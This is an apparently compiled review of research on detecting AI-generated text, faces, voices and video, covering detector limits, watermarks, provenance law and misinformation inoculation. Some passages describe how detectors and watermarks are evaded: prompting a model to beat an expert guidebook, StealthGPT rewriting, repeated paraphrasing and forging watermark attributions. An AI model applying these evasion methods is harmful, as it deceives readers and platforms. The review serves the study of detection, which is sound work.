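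### Readers who write with AI

The best human detectors in this research are people who use language models for their work. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge whether a person or AI had written nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. AI wrote the other half, with the same headlines and similar lengths.

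Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, a d′ of roughly 0.1, which fits the poor results for untrained readers. The other five often used the models for tasks such as editing and copywriting. Without any training or feedback, they flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ above 3, which is well above the best result for portraits.

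The researchers selected only one member of this small group for performance, a frequent user who stood out in a pilot round. They then recruited four more people with a similar background, all of whom also did well. This makes frequent use a good predictor of skill, though it may not be the cause, because people who edit for a living probably read closely anyway.

The five judged 300 articles in all. The AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The group's majority vote was wrong about one article, which o1-pro had written. These models all date from 2024, so the error rate of 1 in 300 shows how well skilled readers could detect that year's AI writing, but it is little evidence of how they would do against the models of late 2026.

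Within that generation, the skill did carry over from one model to another. Three of the readers had never used Claude but still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. OpenAI released o1 in the middle of the experiments, and four of the five readers were good at detecting its articles too.

The exceptions were readers who relied on cues that failed when the model changed. One relied heavily on the words that ChatGPT overuses. When the AI articles came from Claude, this reader missed a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Another had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This did no harm with GPT-4o, but o1-pro wrote more informally, and the reader's hit rate fell from 93% in the previous round to 17%. Neither reader could know that their rule had stopped working, because nobody told them which articles were AI-generated.

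Expert reading is also slow, and each judgment cost $2. Russell and colleagues point out that this is affordable when a student is accused of cheating, but too expensive for a busy forum. Their readers also had several hundred words of polished prose to work with, while a two-line product review contains far fewer clues.

### Pooling many people's judgments

The five readers' majority vote was accurate because they noticed different things. One spotted invented names, another checked whether quotations sounded like speech, and a third looked at how an article flowed. An AI-written article could fool the majority only if it lacked several of these signs at once.

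Pooling judgments helps less when people make the same mistakes. When Dunn's team combined the answers of eight super-recognizers, accuracy improved significantly, but combining the comparison group's answers brought no improvement. Voting cancels errors that differ from person to person, but if most voters believe that older faces are real, a majority vote will repeat that error more consistently than individual voters do. However, Gray and colleagues cite another study in which pooling ordinary people's judgments of faces helped, so the result may depend on which pictures the researchers use.

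The Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, where users debate whether pictures and videos are genuine, offers a test outside the laboratory. Some members post items whose origin they already know, and a bot reveals the answer after 12 hours. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* reports that the community's overall verdict was right for 72.3% of 285 such posts. Answering "real" every time would have been right for 58%. The community missed 24 of 119 AI posts and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones. Its d′ of about 1.3 indicates a fair ability to tell the two apart, and its c of about −0.2 indicates a bias toward answering "AI".

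Individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time, so the crowd added about six percentage points. The crowd was right on 85% of posts with four or more reasoned comments, but there were only 27 of these, and it was right on 45% of the 20 posts with exactly three. These results vary too much to show how large a group needs to be.

The forum also served as a long training course with feedback. Over the year, its users got better at catching AI posts but worse at accepting real ones, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Practice may have only made them more suspicious. But generators improved during the same year, so users' detection skills may have improved even though their accuracy didn't. The forum's membership also changed, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

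Crowds can also help by tracing an item to its source, for example through a reverse image search. Only 3.9% of individual comments with reasons mentioned tracing, compared with 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. Most of those summaries concern posts whose submitters didn't know the answer, where the rules allow looking things up. One person who finds the photographer's original upload can settle a group's argument about shadows. This is a good reason to ask a group, even if no member can see anything wrong with the picture.

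### How long a cue lasts

A clue that people learn to look for works only while generators keep producing it. Russell and colleagues found the names Emily or Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. These names were an excellent clue for readers who knew this, until o1-pro mostly used the names of real people. Such a clue can disappear even when nobody is trying to fool readers. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that a software update or simply a different prompt can also remove visual flaws.

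Publishing a cue also lets people remove it on purpose. Russell's team tested this by paying their expert readers to list the clues they used, compiling the lists into a guidebook, and telling o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone following it. The majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that round. The readers became less confident, and the one whom o1-pro had already fooled caught none of the 30 AI articles, but the other four still found usable clues. For instance, the model had started giving people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than human journalists do.

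That is encouraging, because the clues remained useful even when the prompt listed them. But the attack was mild. Someone with more at stake could generate many drafts and keep whichever one fooled a test reader. A developer could also train a model on the drafts that succeeded. GANs already learn in a similar way, with a network in place of the reader.

Dawel and colleagues argue in reply that overall impressions may last longer than visual flaws, because generators drift toward average faces as a result of how they learn, whereas an extra finger is a mistake that engineers can correct. If they are right, people trained on StyleGAN3 faces should have learned something that also applies to its successors.

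The most direct evidence so far is unfavorable. Ivory and colleagues used fake faces from Adobe Firefly and asked participants to rate how much each face would stand out in a crowd. On a five-point scale, the AI faces averaged 3.18 and the real ones 3.05, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one Dawel's participants learned. Applying the rule "distinctive means human" to these pictures would make someone slightly less accurate. Smooth skin was the cue associated with higher accuracy, and it is much more like the flaws found in older AI images. The generator may not be the whole explanation, because the set also included Black, East Asian, South Asian and white faces, while some of the earlier work on typicality used only white ones.

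*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) supports the typicality argument more than its headline result suggests. In this memory experiment, 54 people saw a series of faces and later had to say which of two faces they had seen before. When both faces were AI-made, they were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% when both were real. They found AI faces harder to tell from one another, as one would expect of faces near the average. Overall, people recognized AI faces more often than real ones (72.9% against 66.6%), which seems to contradict the idea that AI faces are forgettable, but that advantage came entirely from pairs that mixed the two kinds. In mixed pairs, people were right 79.8% of the time when they had seen the AI face and 58.2% when they had seen the real one. This suggests some lean toward choosing the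 AI face, which may have felt more familiar. Participants also rated the AI faces as clearly more attractive, in line with Dawel's list. The AI faces came from the commercial site Generated Photos, so at least some of the six qualities appear outside StyleGAN3.

Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured the averageness of faces from both GANs and diffusion models. They report that averageness does not reliably predict how real a face looks. This counts against the usual explanation of why untrained viewers are fooled. It doesn't count directly against the training, because even if viewers ignore averageness, it could still help them distinguish AI faces from real ones once they learn to use it.

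Some of these cues may survive because developers have little commercial reason to remove them. Customers complain about six-fingered hands, but few complain that a portrait is too attractive, so default output could stay a little too handsome and regular for years. However, a deceiver who has read the list of six qualities can ask for a crooked nose and an awkward expression, or generate fifty faces and keep the most lopsided. Training of this kind is therefore most likely to help people catch deceivers who use the first picture they get, who may include many of those who set up fake profiles in bulk.

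## What machines can still detect when people cannot

Software can sometimes tell AI output from human work even where people are only guessing. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed student volunteers silent five-second clips, real and fake, of people speaking in public. The volunteers called 25.2% of clips fake when the video generator LTX 2.3 had made them from the first frame of a real video, and 24.0% when the clips were real, so they could not tell these fakes from real footage. Three automated detectors did much better, with AUROCs of about 80% to 84%. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real item, so guessing gives 50%.

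Those detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations, yet they still picked up something in the 2026 clips that people missed. So even when people cannot tell that a clip is AI-generated, a machine may still be able to, as those detectors were with clips from LTX 2.3.

### The ceiling on any detector

The accuracy of the best possible detector depends on how much AI output and human output overlap. Statisticians measure this with the *total variation distance*, or TV. Suppose a detector flags a certain set of texts as AI. AI output falls in that set with some probability, and human output does so with another. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any set of texts can produce. It is 0 if people and AI produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

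A set of ticks is simply a rule for flagging texts, so the gap is the rule's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. No judge, human or machine, can achieve a gap larger than TV. This limits balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on AI items and on human items:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the corresponding limit for AUROC:

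AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can exceed a balanced accuracy of 60% or an AUROC of 0.68. For a detector to catch 90% of AI essays while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest students' essays, TV must be at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder, because better language models should imitate human writing more closely and so reduce the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Their estimates of TV fell as models grew, both in small networks trained on artificial data and across four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because developers train them to give useful answers, usually in a recognizable style, and not to reproduce the full variety of human writing.

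Nobody can measure TV directly for real texts or videos, because there are far too many possible ones. A detector's results do give a minimum, though. The people who judged the LTX 2.3 clips had a gap of 1.2 percentage points between hits and false alarms, which shows only that TV is at least about 0.01. The best detector's AUROC of 83.8% is possible only if TV is at least 0.43. Both are correct lower limits, but only the second says much. A judge's failure never shows that TV is small, because the judge may be attending to the wrong features. People look at faces and hands, while one of the three detectors measures how individual pixels change over time. (Part of the difference could come from how the real clips were recorded, though Shykula's team gave all clips the same length, resolution and file format.)

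The ceiling also applies only to single items. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to Sadasivan's team that a detector can often examine many items from the same source, such as all the posts of one social media account. Suppose a detector classifies 60% of single posts correctly, the most that a TV of 0.2 allows. If it judges 101 independent posts from one account and goes with the majority, it will classify the account correctly roughly 98% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, provided that human and AI output differ at all. The number of items needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is measured between single items, so halving that TV quadruples the number needed.

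This helps a platform looking for bots more than it helps a teacher with one essay or a voter with one video, although a longer text gives a detector more evidence. The proof also assumes that everything in the collection has the same origin, so a platform would need a different method for an account whose owner writes most posts and generates a few with AI.

### AI-written text

Commercial detectors were already very accurate on ordinary AI text in 2025. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them and one free model on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews, novels and résumés. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text, or AI text for human text, on medium and long passages. It also performed well on texts of under 50 words and on text rewritten by StealthGPT, a tool for getting AI text past detectors. The other two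 commercial detectors, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, were unreliable on very short texts and easier to fool with StealthGPT.

General-purpose chatbots have since matched these specialized products. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a single document and a simple prompt, without web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram's current version also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no financial conflicts, had found similar accuracy a year earlier.

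A hit rate of 97% with almost no false alarms means TV is about 0.97 or more for the texts in these collections. The human and AI texts hardly overlap, even though most readers in earlier experiments could barely tell such texts apart. The models may have seen some of these public collections during training, but accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on stories that appeared after the models' training data ended.

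More capable models are also better at detection. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy at this task and a broad index of capability. On a test where guessing gives 50%, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. The progress that improves fakes each year therefore also improves the software that detects them, while human sight and hearing stay much the same.

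The results were weaker for texts that a person had thought up and an AI had written or polished. The strongest models recognized the AI prose in only 77% to 81% of these. Some of the errors are debatable, because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one collection, OpAI-Bench, changed only about 2% of the words. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) created OpAI-Bench by having AI revise human documents in eight steps until it had edited every sentence. Half-revised versions were often harder for detectors to classify than either the original or the final version. Much everyday writing now mixes human and AI work in this way, and there may not be a single right answer about which of the two wrote it.

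Models also varied widely at detecting texts in which a person had put an AI's ideas into their own words. Fable 5.2 detected 98% of these texts, but Gemini 4 Argon detected only 30%.

Finding out which AI wrote a text is even harder. Fable 5.2 identified the right developer for almost every text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers, most of which release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this may be because Moonshot trained its model on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. An investigator tracing a disinformation campaign would want to know which model was used, though a teacher checking a student's work may not.

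### Voices and video

Machines don't beat people in every medium. The table shows accuracy in two direct comparisons from 2026. The figure for voices comes from one detector, while those for video are averages over 95.

| Material | People | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| English voice clips, Müller and Choong | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| Deepfakes of YouTube videos, Postiglione and colleagues | 74.3% | 61.0% |
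| Deepfakes of home videos, Postiglione and colleagues | 78.4% | 53.7% |

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested their own detector on clips from 138 voice systems. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% to about 84% on clips from two newer kinds of system, one of which generates speech piece by piece, as a language model generates text. The 94.5% figure may also be too high, because both the training data and the test included public recordings.

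In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 200 people beat the average detector by a wide margin. The study's home videos, which volunteers shot on their own devices, have poor lighting and faces that are often turned away, unlike the videos researchers usually use to train detectors. The average covers 95 detectors, including many that no careful user would choose, but pooling all their scores brought accuracy on home videos to only 60.7%, so the bad detectors were not the only problem.

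People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by flagging real videos. Because their errors differed, combining their judgments helped. On the YouTube videos, the combined judgments were right 94.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% for people alone and 86.9% for detectors alone. On home videos, adding the detectors did not improve on the people's pooled accuracy of about 93%, but it eliminated the remaining pooled verdicts that were both confident and wrong.

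Participants in the *DF26* experiment showed a modest but real ability to detect fake video. They flagged 52.6% of clips from seven generators, which the paper describes as near chance, but only 24% of real clips, giving a d′ of about 0.77. Most of the nine detectors did little better than chance on the full set, and a retraining test suggests why. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one open-weight generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUROC rose to at least 93% on clips from three commercial generators that were not in its training data. On a fourth, Kling 3.0, it stayed at about 70%, and retraining on clips from other generators helped little or made the detector worse. Most of these fakes therefore contain detectable traces, but developers can't easily know in advance which training clips will enable a detector to find them.

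### Marks that developers add on purpose

Ordinary detectors rely on differences that generators leave by accident. A provenance record is a difference that somebody adds deliberately.

For images and video, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes or edits a file attaches a statement of what it did, along with a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. It signs both with a secret key. To check the file, a viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one, which no longer matches if the image or video has changed. The software also uses the signer's public certificate to confirm the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted source.

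A valid record therefore shows that a known signer made this statement about this exact file. It doesn't show that the scene is real, because a camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen. The record is also easy to lose. DesignRush notes that a screenshot or format conversion can strip it.

Plain text has nowhere to put a signed statement, so developers hide a watermark in the choice of words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often has several equally good candidates for the next one. In the scheme Sadasivan's team tested, a secret rule sorts the candidates into "green" and "red" lists at each step, and the model favors green. Anthropic's watermark for Claude also influences these choices, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026).

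Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step, and a watermarked model picks green 65% of the time. In a 200-token text, a person will use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. The model will use about 130, a count that fewer than one in 50,000 human texts would reach by chance. In a 50-token text, the model would use 32 or 33, and a few percent of human texts would reach that count too. In the terms used earlier, the watermark raises TV for anyone who has the key, but a reader without the key notices nothing.

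A text watermark survives copying and pasting, but rewriting can remove it. Sadasivan and colleagues had another AI paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens up to five times, which took around 36 seconds per passage. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters thought most paraphrases preserved the content well. The team also showed that an attacker could work out enough of the watermark's secret rule to write text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the AI.

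Claude's watermark shows that Claude processed a text, but even a genuine watermark can mislead people about who wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the watermark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated.

A missing mark proves much less than a valid one. Suppose that 80% of AI images get a record at creation, that 70% of those records survive sharing, and that half the images in a feed are AI-made. Then 44% of the AI images arrive without a record. If no real photograph has an AI record, an image without one still has a 31% chance of being AI-made, down from 50%. People who take a missing label as a sign of truth, as participants in the labelling experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues did, therefore give it far too much weight.

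### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Anthropic applies its marks worldwide and gives users no way to turn them off.

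The Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text about matters of public interest, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. The voluntary Code describes how companies can meet these duties. It exempts free-form text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which includes many social media posts and product reviews. One of its drafters, cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

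These rules will mainly identify AI output from people who are not trying to hide it. Someone trying to deceive can paraphrase the text, take a screenshot of the image or run an open-weight model with the watermark removed. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that even when a provider complies fully, someone who receives a marked image in a group chat may learn nothing from the mark. The mark helps the recipient only if the chat app checks for it and displays the result.

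### What is left to the person

People who use a detector or a provenance record don't have to spot AI output unaided, but they do have to decide which tool to trust. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, and critics mocked the magazine for relying on a chatbot. The accusation against the author did not stand, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta*'s method was only a few months ahead of its time. But an editor could not have told from Claude's answer how reliable it was, because GPT-4o would have replied just as fluently in 2024, when its judgments of prose were little better than guesses.

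The reasons a model gives can't be safely relied on either. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were widespread. When it used this argument on texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Old test scores can also mislead. One video detector had an AUROC of 94% on an established benchmark and 50% on *DF26*. Buyers need error rates for recent material of the kind the detector will judge, and most can't measure these themselves.

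Jabarian and Imas leave it to whoever sets the policy to decide how suspicious a text must be before it is flagged. They suggest first fixing the highest acceptable rate of false accusations, then comparing how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably with a limit of 0.5%. A university that expels students for cheating should set a lower limit than a website that sends suspicious reviews to a moderator.

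How to act on a detector's result depends on why it mattered whether AI made the content. A bank clerk who learns that a caller's voice is a clone of a customer's can refuse a transfer at once, because the imitation is strong evidence of fraud. An editor who learns that AI wrote an article still has to find out whether it is true.

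## Prebunking and inoculation: what they teach and whether judgment improves

A platform that can't tell which posts are AI-made can still warn users about the tricks that misleading posts use. Prebunking does this, and inoculation is the form psychologists have studied most. Much of today's inoculation teaches people to judge whether a post is manipulative, regardless of who or what wrote it, so in principle it should work as well on AI output as on human writing. But since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether it improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious.

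### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in the 1960s. A vaccine can contain a weakened virus that trains the immune system without causing the disease. McGuire thought that someone who had seen a weak attack on one of their beliefs, and seen it answered, would similarly resist a stronger attack later.

An inoculation message has three parts. In the short videos that *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes, the first part warns viewers that somebody may try to mislead them. The second refutes a particular trick in advance by explaining what is wrong with it. The third is a "microdose", a harmless example of the trick, such as a piece of incoherent reasoning from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The examples are funny, fictional and nonpolitical so that viewers don't suspect the makers of taking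 sides.

Inoculation can also target a single claim. In an experiment described in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, participants read a warning that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, then facts and arguments against the misinformation, and finally the misinformation itself. The preparation partly protected them. The writer of such a message must know roughly which falsehood is coming, but not its exact wording. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, people resisted arguments that the message had not mentioned about as well as those it had refuted.

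McGuire's version had two other limits, as *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* explains. It assumed that people's beliefs were already correct, which is often untrue of controversial subjects, and it gave them rebuttals to read instead of having them work out their own. Later researchers tried to avoid both problems with "broad-spectrum" inoculation, which teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques. The videos cover five of these: emotional language meant to provoke fear or outrage, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of the argument. *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes the goal as a general skill that people can use when fact-checking is too expensive or unavailable.

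Two browser games teach manipulation techniques by having people use them. In *Bad News*, which people have played over a million times, the player spends about 15 minutes building an audience for fake news. The player impersonates people, uses emotional language, polarizes groups, spreads conspiracy theories, trolls, and discredits opponents, and loses if their credibility falls to zero. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute game about COVID-19 that covers fearmongering, fake experts, and conspiracy theories.

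A reader can recognize scapegoating in a post without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote it, but recognizing impersonation depends partly on judging where the content came from, as with the fake RTÉ bulletin.

Manipulation techniques are also only loosely connected with falsehood. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) accept that a message can be emotional without being fallacious, but reply that its author could present the same content without exploiting anyone's emotions. The forecaster who warned of "certain death" before Hurricane Katrina could perhaps have written a calmer bulletin, but fewer people might have left. Van der Linden's team also cite experiments from 2024 by Pennycook and others, in which inoculation improved people's judgments of accuracy only when combined with a prompt to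 think about accuracy, so people can evidently get better at spotting a technique without getting better at spotting falsehoods.

### What the games changed

The dispute began when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated true and false news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. The original papers mostly compared average ratings, and one left out the ratings of true items, so it couldn't show whether players had become better at telling true news from false or just more suspicious of all news.

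For each participant, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUROC, which here is the chance that the person rates a random true story as more credible than a random false one. They also calculated a bias score from −1 to +1, which is higher for people who more readily distrust stories in general. The table gives some of the results.

| Group | People | AUROC, before and after | Bias, before and after |
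|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, +0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | +0.07, +0.24 |
| *Tetris*, control group for the row above | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | +0.03, +0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | +0.05, +0.21 |
| Control group for the row above | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | +0.08, +0.11 |

Distrust rose clearly in all three groups that played an inoculation game, but their ability to tell true stories from false ones hardly changed. The *Go Viral!* players improved from 0.86 to 0.89, but their control group improved almost as much, so most of the gain probably came from rating stories a second time.

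The largest study, which seems to be the best evidence for the games, used true stories that were too easy to recognize as true. The two were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt either one. The false stories were more obscure, such as a claim that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. A game that made people suspicious of anything unfamiliar would therefore have lowered only the ratings of false stories, which would have looked like better judgment.

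The 2020 experiment in the second row used true stories that were about as obscure as the false ones, including one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. Participants gave these true stories the top rating about 10% of the time, compared with 60% for the stories about the wall and Brexit. With these items, *Bad News* lowered trust in both true and false stories.

This is good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but weaker evidence that they taught nothing. The 2020 experiment had only 96 players and three true stories, and its margin of error allowed for an improvement of up to 0.29 standard deviations, a respectable result for 15 minutes of play. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's Bayesian analysis only moderately favored no improvement in that group.

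The warning itself may explain part of the extra suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered people's belief in both true and false headlines. A warning doesn't help people identify which items are misleading, so any improvement in discrimination has to come from the refutation and the example. If people remember the warning but forget the explanation, the message would mostly make them more suspicious.

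### Why the larger analyses disagree

Proponents of inoculation responded with a much larger dataset. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more skeptical or more credulous overall.

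Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' research group. This made the raw data easy to obtain, but any flaw the experiments share would also affect the pooled result, however many people took part. For example, if the group's false items tended to have unusually obvious signs of manipulation, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging the misinformation they meet elsewhere. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and praises the analysis for its open data and for stating its methods in advance, but mentions an independent experiment in which inoculation increased skepticism without improving discrimination.

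A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, drew on 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that inoculation, like media literacy training, did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false and made them more inclined to call information false.

Few of the preprint's 30,530 participants received inoculation alone. Its supplement lists 729 in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one, not counting 1,466 who received inoculation together with feedback. The others were in control groups or received something else, such as media literacy training or payment for accurate answers. In the main analysis, inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with an interval from −0.127 to 0.144. A gain at the top of that range would still be useful. Someone who catches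 60 of 100 false stories and wrongly rejects 20 of 100 true ones would catch about 65 false stories without rejecting any more true ones. The estimated shift toward answering "false" was 0.104, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.212, which barely excludes zero.

The preprint's method of calculating d′ could also have hidden some improvement, because it converted ratings into two answers, "true" and "false". It treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing values. Exclusions came to 27.7% overall. If someone rates a true story 6 out of 7 and, after training, lowers a false story from 7 to 5, the true story now ranks above the false one. An AUROC based on all seven points would register this improvement. After conversion, both stories count as "true" before and after training, so the improvement disappears. Excluding people who chose the midpoint also removed those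 who were unsure, and training may well have its largest effect on them.

In the same analysis, paying people for correct answers raised d′ by about 0.2 without making them more suspicious. Being paid doesn't teach anyone to recognize a false story, so people must already have had some ability they weren't bothering to use.

Results also depend on the test items and on which manipulation technique is taught. *Tune in to the prebunking network*, by Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), tested six videos on about 3,200 people, using both manipulative and harmless posts. All six made people better at flagging manipulative posts, but only the videos on polarization and the straw man fallacy (misstating an opponent's view to make it easier to attack) significantly improved their ability to tell the two kinds of post apart. The video on moving the goalposts (demanding new evidence each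 time someone meets the old demand) seemed to make people distrust relevant posts in general.

This suggests that some techniques are easier to teach than others. Readers can usually spot scapegoating from the text alone, but to tell whether someone has moved the goalposts, they need to know what that person asked for earlier. An average result for "inoculation" therefore depends on how many hard techniques it includes.

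The trial in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also found an uneven benefit. An inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements in favor of delaying climate action. It had practically no effect on how they judged true statements in favor of delay, so it had not made them suspicious of that whole side of the debate. However, it did not help them judge false statements in favor of climate action.

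Many studies did not collect the data needed to show whether judgment improves. Of the 42 studies pooled in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 measured how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people could tell it from real information. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, but both of its outcomes concern only misleading content.

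Pfänder and Altay, who are running a separate signal detection analysis, concluded in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (June 2025) that it was "not (yet) clear" whether training of this kind makes people better at telling true news from false or just more skeptical. Their earlier work combined 303 results from 67 papers and 40 countries. In 298 of those results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, and in 203, they made more mistakes by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. If people already lean slightly toward doubt, training that only makes them more skeptical would worsen that bias.

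A good video on a visible technique probably makes people slightly better at judging whether content is manipulative. The evidence that the games do so is weaker, and there is little reason to think that either does much to help people judge whether content is true.

### Inoculation in real feeds

People on social media can swipe past an inoculation video that laboratory participants have to watch. Van der Linden and colleagues tested a 19-second advertisement on Instagram, which reached 375,597 users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. It warned of emotional manipulation and gave a made-up example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, users saw a poll asking whether a different headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 people who answered after seeing the advertisement, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of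 403 people in a control group.

The difference of 21 points is much larger than the 5 to 10 points an earlier field study found on YouTube. But the two groups were not quite comparable. The researchers assigned people by birth month, which is a sensible substitute for random assignment, but then polled only the 12% of the treatment group who had watched at least half the video. People who watch half an advertisement about online manipulation probably care about the subject more than most. If the video helped these viewers by 21 points and did nothing for everyone else, the average benefit across all the users it reached would be about 2.6 points. Fewer than 1% of the users polled in either group answered, so the respondents were also self-selected in that way.

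The poll also can't separate sensitivity from bias. Its only headline was manipulative, so there is a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. The result would have been the same if the video had led viewers to answer "fearmongering" 60% of the time whatever the headline. The question asked which of two techniques the headline used, not whether it was manipulative, and the advertisement had just given viewers an example of one of those techniques.

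The control group's 38% is also odd, since guessing would produce 50%. Perhaps few people know the term "false dilemma", and someone who thinks a headline is untrue may choose the answer with "false" in it. If so, the video helped partly by clarifying the terms. A better poll would have included an alarming but honest headline and the answer "neither", though Instagram's poll format allows only one question with two options.

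*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) included harmless posts as well as manipulative ones. The researchers ran 13 surveys with 19,735 people, using videos from a campaign that reached over 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. The videos covered scapegoating, discrediting and decontextualization (presenting something real in a misleading context). People who watched them got better at telling manipulative from harmless content, naming the technique and deciding what to share.

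The effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. At the low end, the average person who had seen a video would do better than 53% of people who had not, and at the high end better than 65%. The 50-second videos worked more consistently than the 20-second ones, but campaigns may struggle to use them because viewers are more likely to skip longer advertisements. These results are the best evidence that technique training improves discrimination on a large scale, although several of the researchers also work on the inoculation program whose results are disputed.

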